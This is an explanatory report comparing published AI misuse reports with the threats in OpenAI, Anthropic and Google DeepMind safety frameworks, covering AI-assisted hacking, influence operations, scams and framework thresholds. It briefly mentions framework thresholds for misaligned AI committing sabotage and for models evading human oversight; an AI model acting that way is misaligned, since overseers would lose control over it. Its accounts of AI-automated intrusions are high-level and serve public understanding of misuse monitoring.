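# What AI developers' misuse reports found, compared with the threats their safety frameworks anticipated

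## What misuse reports are and how they are made

A misuse report is an AI developer's published account of malicious users it found and banned. Three companies publish them regularly: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). The users include government hackers, criminal gangs, spyware vendors, propaganda groups and individuals acting alone. For each case, the company describes who the users seem to have been, what they asked the model to do and, as far as the company could tell, what resulted.

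The same companies also publish safety frameworks, which are policies written in advance that list the severe risks a developer tracks and what it will do when its models reach set levels of ability. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the Frontier Safety Framework. Each listed risk has a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what steps, with what help from AI, and how severe the harm would be. A framework is therefore partly a forecast, and misuse reports are the nearest thing to a public record of how the forecast turned out. Comparing the two can help show whether the people the companies caught resembled those they had prepared for, and whether those people used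 AI in more mundane or more advanced ways than expected.

Misuse reports include some activity that safety frameworks don't cover, which complicates the comparison. Investigators ban people for breaking the developer's rules for users, called the usage policy. Those rules forbid many things that no framework tracks, such as ordinary fraud.

Developers also differ over what counts as uplift, the usual word for how much more someone can do with AI than with other available tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) divides it into speed, scale and depth. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) applies a stricter test to its hacking cases, which is whether the model gave users an ability they could not have got from public sources. If a gang uses AI to send ten times as many phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords), in better English,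 that is a large uplift by Anthropic's measure but none by OpenAI's. One company may therefore report "significant uplift" and another "no novel capabilities" for much the same behaviour.

### The reports so far

OpenAI published the first misuse report in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had, by its own count, disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. Its reports from this period are collections of cases. The October 2025 report covers Russian-speaking malware developers, scam centres, surveillance proposals and influence operations, which are covert efforts to sway public opinion, usually by hiding who is behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, is also a collection.

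By the middle of 2026, OpenAI was also publishing narrower reports. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covers two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, covers a single campaign. OpenAI also publishes cases from its longer reports on separate pages, as it did with the *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026).

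Google's first full account was *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published in January 2025. It came from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, the team that tracks hackers and propagandists across Google's products. Google did the research over the course of 2024, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. In the foreword, Google complained that much of the discussion of AI and hacking was "confined to theoretical research" and did not necessarily match what attackers were doing. Google concluded that attackers had become more productive but had not gained new capabilities.

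Google then named the series *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* and has published it roughly quarterly, in November 2025 and in February, May, September and November 2026. The November 2025 issue described malware that queries an AI model while running. A year later, Google described an intrusion that its analysts believed had run from start to finish without a human.

Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025, then a long one in September 2026 that covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It sorted those cases into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is an ordinary technique, but Anthropic treats it as misuse when someone does it covertly and against the owner's terms. Anthropic gives many of the groups it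 catches a GTG ("Generative Threat Group") number, such as GTG-20006, so that it can refer to them whether or not it knows who their members are.

### From a text message to a published case

Anthropic describes its procedure on a page titled *Threat Intelligence*. Investigators get leads from automated detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. They then read through the activity to work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who they were. The company bans the accounts, uses what it learned to improve its filters and policies, and shares the findings with governments, other companies and sometimes the public.

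OpenAI's October 2025 report gives an example, an investment scam whose operators were probably in Cambodia. They used ChatGPT to write cold-call text messages and sent them in bulk to American phone numbers. One message reached an OpenAI investigator. OpenAI does not say whether that text started the inquiry or only contributed to it, but it let investigators see the scam as a victim would, as well as through the operators' use of ChatGPT.

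The texts invited people to WhatsApp groups whose names resembled a real investment firm's. Anyone who joined soon saw half a dozen accounts discussing investments, one posing as an expert and the others as more or less confident investors. The scammers had written the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. When WhatsApp banned the groups, the operators went back to ChatGPT for an excuse, that a competitor had falsely reported them, and the OpenAI investigator saw that message too. OpenAI banned the operation's accounts and published the case with others from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

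Attribution is often the least certain part of a misuse report. OpenAI called this operation "likely" Cambodian and named nobody. The term state-linked actor covers any group that investigators attribute to a government or merely associate with one, and the evidence for the link varies a lot. In one hacking case in the same report, someone had reportedly used the email address behind a ChatGPT account to send phishing messages that outside security firms were already tracking. In another, OpenAI declined to attribute the activity even though the users wrote in Korean, kept hours that fitted the Korean time zone, and pursued the sort of targets that North Korean hackers pursue.

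Outsiders can test parts of some cases once they are public. OpenAI's August 2026 report concerned accounts in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. The institute's website listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The Jerusalem Post noted that the institute rejected the allegations as reported by the French newspaper Le Monde. Outsiders could check this case because the campaign left public material to examine, but they usually have nothing to look up when someone has debugged malware in a chat window.

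### What each company can see

OpenAI and Anthropic mainly see what their own users do on their platforms, sometimes in close detail. OpenAI found that a scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places, and that some of its workers asked about the criminal penalties for online scamming. But the companies see little of what happens off their platforms. When a user took code away, OpenAI generally could not verify what happened to it. When a user who was probably connected to a Chinese government entity asked for help with a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs, OpenAI could not confirm whether anyone had built the system.

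Many requests are also hard to judge even when developers can see them. Translating a text, fixing a script and building a website are all dual-use tasks, meaning they can serve harmless or harmful ends. OpenAI says that "a meaningful share" of threat activity is of this kind, so it looks for patterns in how an account behaves rather than at single prompts. Users have also adapted. One scam network asked ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, which people online had begun to treat as a sign of AI writing. Others spread their work across several companies' models, so no single developer sees all of it.

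Google can draw on more sources of information. For its January 2025 report, it started with groups it already tracked and matched their technical traces to activity on Gemini. Analysts then reviewed the prompts with help from a language model. Google found government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries, and sorted much of what they asked by stage of attack, from scouting a target to breaking in and taking data. This method is good at finding known hackers who use Gemini, but it would probably miss a newcomer.

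The later reports rely more on evidence from outside Gemini. Google owns Mandiant, a firm that organisations call in after a break-in, and its analysts also collect malware wherever they find it. In November 2025 they described a program that Russian government hackers had used against Ukraine. While running, the program queried Qwen, another company's model, for its next commands. In May 2026 they described attack code for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. They did not believe that Gemini had written the code, but they concluded that some AI model had helped because the script was full of textbook-style explanations and included a severity score that the model had made up.

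Although Google has this wider view, it can't read the prompts that people send to other companies' models, so it has to infer the use of AI from what attackers leave behind. Greg Otto reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) that the evidence for the automated intrusion of November 2026 included victim data on a server the attackers had used and Russian-language comments in their code. Google did not attribute the intrusion to a particular group or state.

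Google occasionally sees both how a group used Gemini and what the group did afterwards. Its February 2026 report described a group that used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and that Google saw sending phishing messages to all of those accounts shortly afterwards. Google also saw the influence operators in that report use Gemini to make articles and images, but it never found the material in circulation.

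### What the reports can and cannot show

These reports include only cases that a company caught and chose to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse. The reports rarely give the totals needed to work out how common misuse is. Google wrote that Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of Gemini use by influence operators, but that figure covers only the operators it had identified. The claim by Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* is, as the title indicates, an assumption. Adding up the companies' cases doesn't give a total either, because the same actor can appear in more than one company's reports. OpenAI found that an actor from one of its own earlier reports was behind an operation that Anthropic had exposed.

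Claims about impact are even weaker. OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. It put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because the operation appeared to have partnerships with British websites. Outside researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional, and OpenAI revised the rating.

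A well-documented case proves that a kind of misuse exists, but not how common it is, and the lack of a case proves very little. As of September 2026, Google had not seen attackers discover and exploit zero-days entirely without human involvement, CyberInsider reported. Ten weeks later, Google described hackers whose system analysed newly released patches, identified the flaws behind them and broke in unattended. Hackers may not have been doing anything similar in September, or Google may not yet have found them.

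## What the developers expected

A safety framework can show what a developer expected only if it was written before the case in question. Developers keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and the company issued a ninth that July. Anyone judging a hacking case from August 2025 therefore has to use the May 2025 policy rather than the current one, which treats hacking differently.

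Before 2023, researchers mostly asked which crimes and abuses AI would make easier. The frameworks address the narrower question of how capable a model must be before it could help someone cause a disaster.

### Early forecasts: cheaper phishing and propaganda

The broadest early forecast was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and colleagues published in February 2018. Its 26 authors included OpenAI staff, and two of them, Clark and Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. They expected that over about the next five years, AI would expand existing threats by making attacks cheaper, create some new threats, and make the typical attack better targeted and harder to trace.

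Phishing was their clearest example. A criminal could send one generic message to a million people, or spend hours of skilled work researching one victim and writing a message that person would believe. They expected AI to do the research and writing, so that criminals could send personal messages in bulk. In 2016, John Seymour and Philip Tully had already demonstrated a system that wrote phishing tweets tailored to each target.

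Many of their other predictions match cases that developers now report. They expected criminals to automate their conversations with ransomware victims (people whose files are held for ransom), hackers to find software flaws faster, propagandists to tailor disinformation to individuals, and governments to use AI to sift surveillance data and suppress dissent. They also worried about terrorists using commercial drones. Biological weapons, which later dominated the frameworks, had no heading of their own.

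OpenAI acted on similar fears in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of passable English, but withheld the largest version. It worried that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. Over the next nine months, OpenAI released larger and larger versions while it and outside partners looked for signs of misuse. When it released the full model in November 2019, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was the first time a developer had checked a forecast of this kind against events. The result was little guide to how people would use better models, since GPT-2's writing often became incoherent and a propagandist would have had to throw away much of it.

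The most detailed early forecast concerned influence operations. Josh Goldstein, Girish Sastry, Micah Musser and colleagues from Georgetown University, the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* in January 2023, thirteen months before OpenAI's first misuse report. They expected lower costs to bring in more propagandists, including firms that run campaigns for hire. Existing campaigns would grow, and tactics that had been too expensive, such as arguing with people one at a time, would become affordable. They also expected the writing to improve. A campaign that had exposed itself by posting the same text from hundreds of accounts could give each account its own wording.

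None of these forecasts specified a minimum level of harm. The 2018 forecast was right if criminals sent more convincing phishing messages at lower cost, however much money victims lost.

### OpenAI: from four categories to five criteria

OpenAI published a beta, the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. According to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, OpenAI committed to limiting the development or deployment of a model depending on its level of risk. The framework covered four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Each had four risk levels, from Low to Critical.

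The lower levels described fairly ordinary misuse. A model reached Medium in cybersecurity if it made hackers more productive at tasks such as choosing targets or turning a known flaw into a working attack. A model reached Critical, the highest level, in persuasion if it could get almost anyone to act against their own interests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dates from 15 April 2025 and is much narrower. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It would track a capability only if the risk met five criteria:

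- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which the capability leads to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could plausibly reach the level just described.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

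Three categories met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a research category, meaning it would study the risk without setting thresholds for it. It removed persuasion from the framework.

OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had not affected its decisions. That makes sense for a policy about when to hold back a model, but it removed the level closest to what investigators were finding. Google had concluded three months earlier that attackers were becoming more productive without gaining new capabilities, which is roughly what Medium had described.

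Two cyber thresholds remained. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with decent defences, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter to a real attacker. At this level, OpenAI is concerned that automation could multiply the attacks people already carry out and tip the balance against defenders.

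OpenAI's Critical level covers new kinds of attack. A model with access to software tools reaches this level if it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI imagined a single actor using such a model to break into military or industrial systems.

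OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and must stop developing a model rated Critical until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. OpenAI has since treated models as High in cybersecurity, and it slowed the release of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out Critical, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

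The biological thresholds are more specific about who might do the harm. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives a "novice" real help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in the field. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it lets an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or if it completes the whole process of making a threat once someone has connected the model to laboratory equipment.

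In April 2025, OpenAI also said its tests had shown that even its most advanced models, with all safeguards removed, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and hacking. It added that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could pose such risks. That statement is closer to a forecast than anything in the thresholds, and it came shortly before the hacking campaigns of 2025.

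OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its bar for harm is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, and includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, explicitly including influence operations and election interference. When OpenAI (2026) published it, the company wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so both documents apply.

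The new document has three cyber tiers. Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat High and Critical, though OpenAI now specifies in Tier 2 that the help goes to small organisations. Tier 1 covers models that offer no more than public resources do, or that give material technical help to live operations using known methods. OpenAI's examples include campaigns against several organisations at once. So OpenAI's published policies again cover the kind of activity that had fallen under Medium. But OpenAI wrote the document after more than two years of misuse reports, so it can't count as a prediction of the cases in them.

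### Anthropic: hacking on the watch list, then off it

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, matched levels of capability with safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. In tentative notes about a future level, Anthropic suggested that a model might belong there once AI had become the main source of national security risk in a major area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic dropped this idea from later versions.

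In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around capability thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research. It put hacking on a separate list of capabilities that needed investigation, where it stayed through 2025. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, took effect on 14 May and is the most relevant version for the hacking cases Anthropic disclosed in August and November of that year.

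The entry in version 2.2 covers models that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic's examples were chains of new zero-days, complex malware, and extensive intrusions that defenders would struggle to detect. It promised to consult experts, to test models before or after release, and to consider restricting access to models with advanced hacking abilities. It set no threshold at which test results would require particular safeguards. Anthropic had foreseen the possibility of large automated intrusions and described them fairly well, but had not decided how it would respond.

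By contrast, the weapons thresholds in version 2.2 came with required safeguards and described whom a model might help. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It reached CBRN-4 if it could substantially advance the work of a moderately resourced state programme.

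Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. Since then it has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and has four thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons:** a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons, and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage.
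- **New chemical and biological weapons:** a well-funded team with a model can do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, or more.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** AI systems have enough access and skill that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely.
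- **Automated research:** AI can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security.

None of them covers hacking, and the watch list is gone. Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields that automated research might speed up, but it tests only for progress in AI research itself. Its definition of catastrophe is also stricter than OpenAI's, requiring harms on the scale of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

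Anthropic worries about hacking even though its framework sets no threshold for it. Its August 2026 risk report, a periodic assessment that the policy requires, has no chapter on hacking and gives it no rating. But the security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), concluded that hacking was the biggest single reason for changes across the whole document. Anthropic had also kept a model called Mythos 5 from general release after tests showed a leap in its hacking ability.

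### Google DeepMind: from weak targets to severe harm

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The first version of its framework, published in May 2024, had two for hacking. A model reached one if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. It reached the other if it could enable an amateur to carry out a sophisticated and severe attack, such as one that disrupts critical national infrastructure.

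Of the three companies' thresholds, the one for opportunistic attacks most resembles ordinary cybercrime. Unusually, it did not require a hardened target, a new method or a catastrophe. An attack on a small firm with old software and weak passwords would meet it, as long as the model handled the whole attack.

In February 2025 Google DeepMind kept that level but replaced the criterion about amateurs with a requirement that the model cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published on 17 April, has a single cyber level, which a model reaches if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model that could repeatedly break into poorly defended companies would have met the 2024 definition, but whether it meets the current one depends on how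 much damage those break-ins would do in total.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, which it still calls exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm as the likely result. The definition specifies that this happens "over the course of interactions with the model". It therefore fits a chatbot that persuades its users much better than it fits a propagandist who asks a model for fifty articles and posts them under false names, because the people who read those articles never interact with the model.

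The April 2026 version also introduced tracked capability levels, which sit below the critical ones and cover significant but not severe harm. Google set one for CBRN weapons and another for models that could evade human oversight. It set none for hacking or manipulation, though it may add more later. Google therefore lowered the threshold for weapons but not for hacking, even though the public record of weapons misuse was thin and its own analysts had been documenting the use of AI in hacking for more than a year.

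The table shows how the three companies had treated each kind of misuse up to July 2026.

| Kind of misuse | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Thresholds since December 2023 | On a watch list from October 2024 to February 2026; no threshold | Thresholds since May 2024 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Thresholds since December 2023 | Covered since September 2023 | Biological since May 2024, chemical later |
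| Influence operations | Persuasion levels until April 2025; manipulation in the legal framework since May 2026 | No threshold | Exploratory manipulation level since September 2025 |
| Fraud | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Surveillance | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Conventional weapons | No threshold | Only as a field that automated research might speed up | No threshold |

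### Why the frameworks leave harms out

A company's usage policy may forbid an activity even if its safety framework sets no threshold for it. Developers leave these harms out of their frameworks for several reasons, some better than others.

The most common reason is severity. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that persuasion risks didn't fit its criteria, and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as standards for marking AI-generated content. Its announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said that OpenAI would address them through its rules on model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse. The staff who report on misuse therefore took over a risk that the framework had previously tracked.

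OpenAI's 2026 legal framework covers manipulation again, but this changes little in practice. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations. A test can show that a model writes persuasive articles, but whether anyone reads them depends on the accounts, the audience and the platforms.

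Fraud is a clearer example of what a severity test can miss, because scams take fairly small amounts from a great many people and the total may be enormous. Under the legal framework, OpenAI counts losses "arising from a single incident", so ten thousand separate thefts of $100,000 each would add up to $1 billion without meeting the definition. The April 2025 criteria have no such wording, but fraud would still have difficulty meeting them because it is hardly net new, and banks and courts can sometimes recover the money.

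Another reason is that some threats are hard to measure. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it didn't yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to make commitments about it. It also couldn't yet say what the threshold or safeguards for hacking should be, and added that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary because defenders could use the same abilities. Google DeepMind also cites automated defence as a reason not to demand the tightest security for models that are good at hacking. Uncertainty is a fair reason to delay setting a threshold, but it doesn't show that the harm will be small.

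Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the company's general method for choosing which threats to focus on. Anthropic gives priority to threats that are likely, would do great damage, and are clearly made worse by AI. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. It also gives priority to threats that come with little warning, since prevention matters more when there is no time to respond. Anthropic explained why it chose its four threats, but its list doesn't show which criteria hacking failed to meet.

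Hacking does well on some of these tests because it is common and AI has an obvious role in it. Biological attacks have been rare, so they must top the list because of the damage they could do and the expectation that AI will make them easier. Anthropic most likely left hacking out because it doesn't think hacking would be catastrophic enough by itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, said he understood this argument but found the exclusion "odd, even now", because in practice Anthropic needed to deal with the risk.

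OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its research list partly because building one takes fissile material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge that a chatbot can't supply. It also pointed out that the risk can only be fully studied in a classified setting. It still considered nuclear risks potentially more severe than radiological ones, so leaving a threat out of the tracked categories doesn't always mean a developer thinks it would do less harm.

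### What would count against a threshold

A capability threshold is a claim that if a model can do a certain thing, the risk of severe harm rises enough to call for stronger safeguards. It doesn't mean that anyone will do that thing, or that people will do nothing harmful with weaker models. If a gang uses a model below OpenAI's High cyber threshold to write better phishing emails, even ones that fool many people, that isn't evidence against the threshold unless the damage becomes severe.

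The judgement that a particular model is below a threshold is easier to test. Google treats such a model as acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities" needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. If someone used that model to cause a disaster, and the model made a substantial difference, either the tests were wrong or the threshold was too high. The same test applies to OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models couldn't yet pose severe risks in areas like hacking, even without safeguards.

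A smaller case can also count against a judgement if it shows that the model had an ability the developer thought it lacked. Suppose a developer's tests indicate that a model can't run an attack from start to finish against a well-defended company. Hackers later give it better tools and it does so, but they steal nothing of value. The harm would be slight, yet the developer would have underestimated the model. OpenAI allows for this by treating each round of tests as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since users may find ways to get more out of it.

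Cases involving models above a threshold are harder to interpret. Severe harm from such a model would count against the safeguards, since the developer had already recognised the danger. If no severe harm occurs, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried to cause it. Developers also treat a model as having crossed a threshold when they can't rule out that it has, so a High rating doesn't prove that the model has the abilities that define that rating.

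Anthropic never set a threshold for hacking. A severe cyberattack with Claude would therefore count against the decision to give priority to other threats, but it wouldn't contradict any finding that the model was below a threshold.

Past misuse can also affect how developers apply their frameworks. Google says it may consider the "historical incidence and severity of related events" when deciding whether safeguards are adequate, so frequent attempts at misuse would be a reason to strengthen them. OpenAI also calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but it warns that some safeguards must protect against harms that have never happened. The absence of past incidents is weak evidence about the risk of such harms.

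### Four questions for each case

The frameworks define danger in several ways, so a single verdict of "worse than expected" or "milder than expected" would leave out a lot. The following sections instead use four questions to compare the reports with the frameworks.

The developers worried most that AI would make less capable attackers more dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their weapons thresholds around people with basic technical training, and Google DeepMind's 2024 cyber levels included an amateur attacking national infrastructure. Some thresholds also covered experts and well-funded teams.

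In a misuse case, the AI may have answered questions, written text or code for a person to use, or carried out parts of an operation as an agent, which is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps by running tools and commands. OpenAI's research categories include long-range autonomy, the ability to complete a series of actions long enough to carry out a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it. How many decisions people still made therefore matters as much as how much work the AI did.

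OpenAI's cyber thresholds separate a greater number of familiar attacks (High) from attacks with no precedent (Critical). Whether a model's help counts as new depends on what it is compared with, and developers use different baselines. For its weapons thresholds, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. OpenAI's misuse reports apply a stricter test by comparing the model's help with what is available from public sources. As free AI models improve, fewer cases will pass that test, even when the model has given the user far more than anyone could have had in 2021.

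OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Its legal framework includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and Anthropic's policy focuses on harm that destabilises global systems. Most misuse that a company can catch will fall far short of these levels. Users' attempts have to be kept separate from what they achieved, because a developer that bans an account early may never learn what the user would have done next.

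## Influence operations

Early forecasters feared that AI would make propaganda cheap to produce and, separately, that it would change minds on a large scale. OpenAI's persuasion levels, which it dropped in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's exploratory level for manipulation both concern the second fear. The misuse reports contain plenty of evidence of cheap propaganda and almost none of mass persuasion, though developers can observe propaganda being written far more easily than they can observe its effects.

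In May 2024, OpenAI announced for the first time that it had shut down influence operations. They included Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitates news websites, and Spamouflage, a Chinese network that posts across many platforms. Both were already well known. According to Michigan Public (2024), both used OpenAI's tools to write comments in several languages, and Doppelganger also used them to translate articles. A year later, Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reported that OpenAI had disrupted ten malicious operations of various kinds in three months, four of them probably Chinese. One of those four used ChatGPT to write short comments in English, Chinese and Urdu.

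### Rating an operation

Ben Nimmo, a disinformation researcher who later joined OpenAI, proposed the Breakout Scale in 2020 for investigators who can see where a post has spread but don't know what the people behind it wanted to achieve. The table lists the six categories from Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. It also shows how Anthropic rated eight operations in September 2026, and how OpenAI rated five in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and its June and August reports.

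| Category | How far the operation spreads | Operations rated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Kenyan political tweets; "Tech and Tariffs" |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | GTG-54002; Malaysian election platform; Iranian exile network |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Iranian state bodies; Bangladeshi fake news; campaign linked to the United Arab Emirates; "Fish Food"; International Burke Institute |
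| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | Central African radio; "Trolling Stone"; "No Bell" |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | None |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

Anthropic traced the influence operation GTG-54002 to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that appeared to sell political influence to clients. In mid-2025 the operators registered domains for about 70 news websites within ten weeks. They used Claude to write articles for the sites and rewrite real journalists' stories, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different readers. The bylines named journalists who didn't exist. Each site had its own X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts posted comments. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. On 11 September 2025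 its sites ran almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, a fairly strong sign that they weren't independent newsrooms.

Anthropic rated the network Category Two. The network was above Category One because it used X as well as its own websites, but Anthropic found little engagement from real people and no spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. If groups of real users on several platforms had begun sharing the articles, the network would have reached Category Three, and a story in a real newspaper would have raised it to Category Four. The number of articles it published did not affect the rating.

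The scale also gives little weight to audience size. The operation that OpenAI named "Trolling Stone" defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and harassed the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone* for its coverage of him. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions each, but OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Four because some Argentine news sites had published its articles. OpenAI put "Fish Food" lower, at the high end of Category Three, although its material appeared on a Telegram channel with 1.4 million subscribers.

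Investigators also have some discretion in assigning categories. Anthropic put an Iranian exile network with its own satellite television in only Category Two. It put an operation that broadcast through a radio station its backers had created in Category Four, partly because local news outlets had picked up the station's material.

### A great deal of work for few readers

The largest operation in the 2026 reports relied little on ChatGPT. In October 2025 a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to edit a status report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's plan. Other status reports described a programme of "cyber special operations", with 300 staff in one province, similar teams elsewhere and thousands of accounts.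 The teams had also tried Chinese models they could run on their own machines, including DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI couldn't verify all of this, but it found online activity that matched some of it.

The results were poor even by the user's own account. One unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, about 0.3 per cent, had received more than 300 shares or comments. Officials who write status reports usually have reasons to exaggerate their success, so the user's low figures are fairly believable. The user also reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in its first few days. OpenAI found that hardly anyone had viewed the material about Takaichi. None of the videos on one YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108.

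OpenAI also found no meaningful spread of the two campaigns in its June 2026 report. In "Data Center Bandwagon", operators who probably worked for a Chinese technology company with government clients posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills. They posted comic strips about the auctions in which grid operators secure future power supplies, with hashtags such as #capacityauction. In "Tech and Tariffs", another group made cartoons that attacked American trade policy, and asked ChatGPT to show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. A connected set of X accounts falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI still considered the campaigns significant because Chinese operators were testing messages against American AI infrastructure. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of their significance, since it depends on data centres and one of the networks had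 attacked it directly.

The operators behind the International Burke Institute tried to make it look respectable. Its website had a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia and a large collection of research. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The site credited one of these, about migration, to an Australian professor of food science. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site, and the articles didn't come from OpenAI's models. Most of the posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three.

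Meta took down related activity on Facebook and Instagram, and found that the operators had also tried to place fake papers on real academic websites. Jessica Brandt, who described that attempt for the Council on Foreign Relations, thought AI was "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" foreign influence operations.

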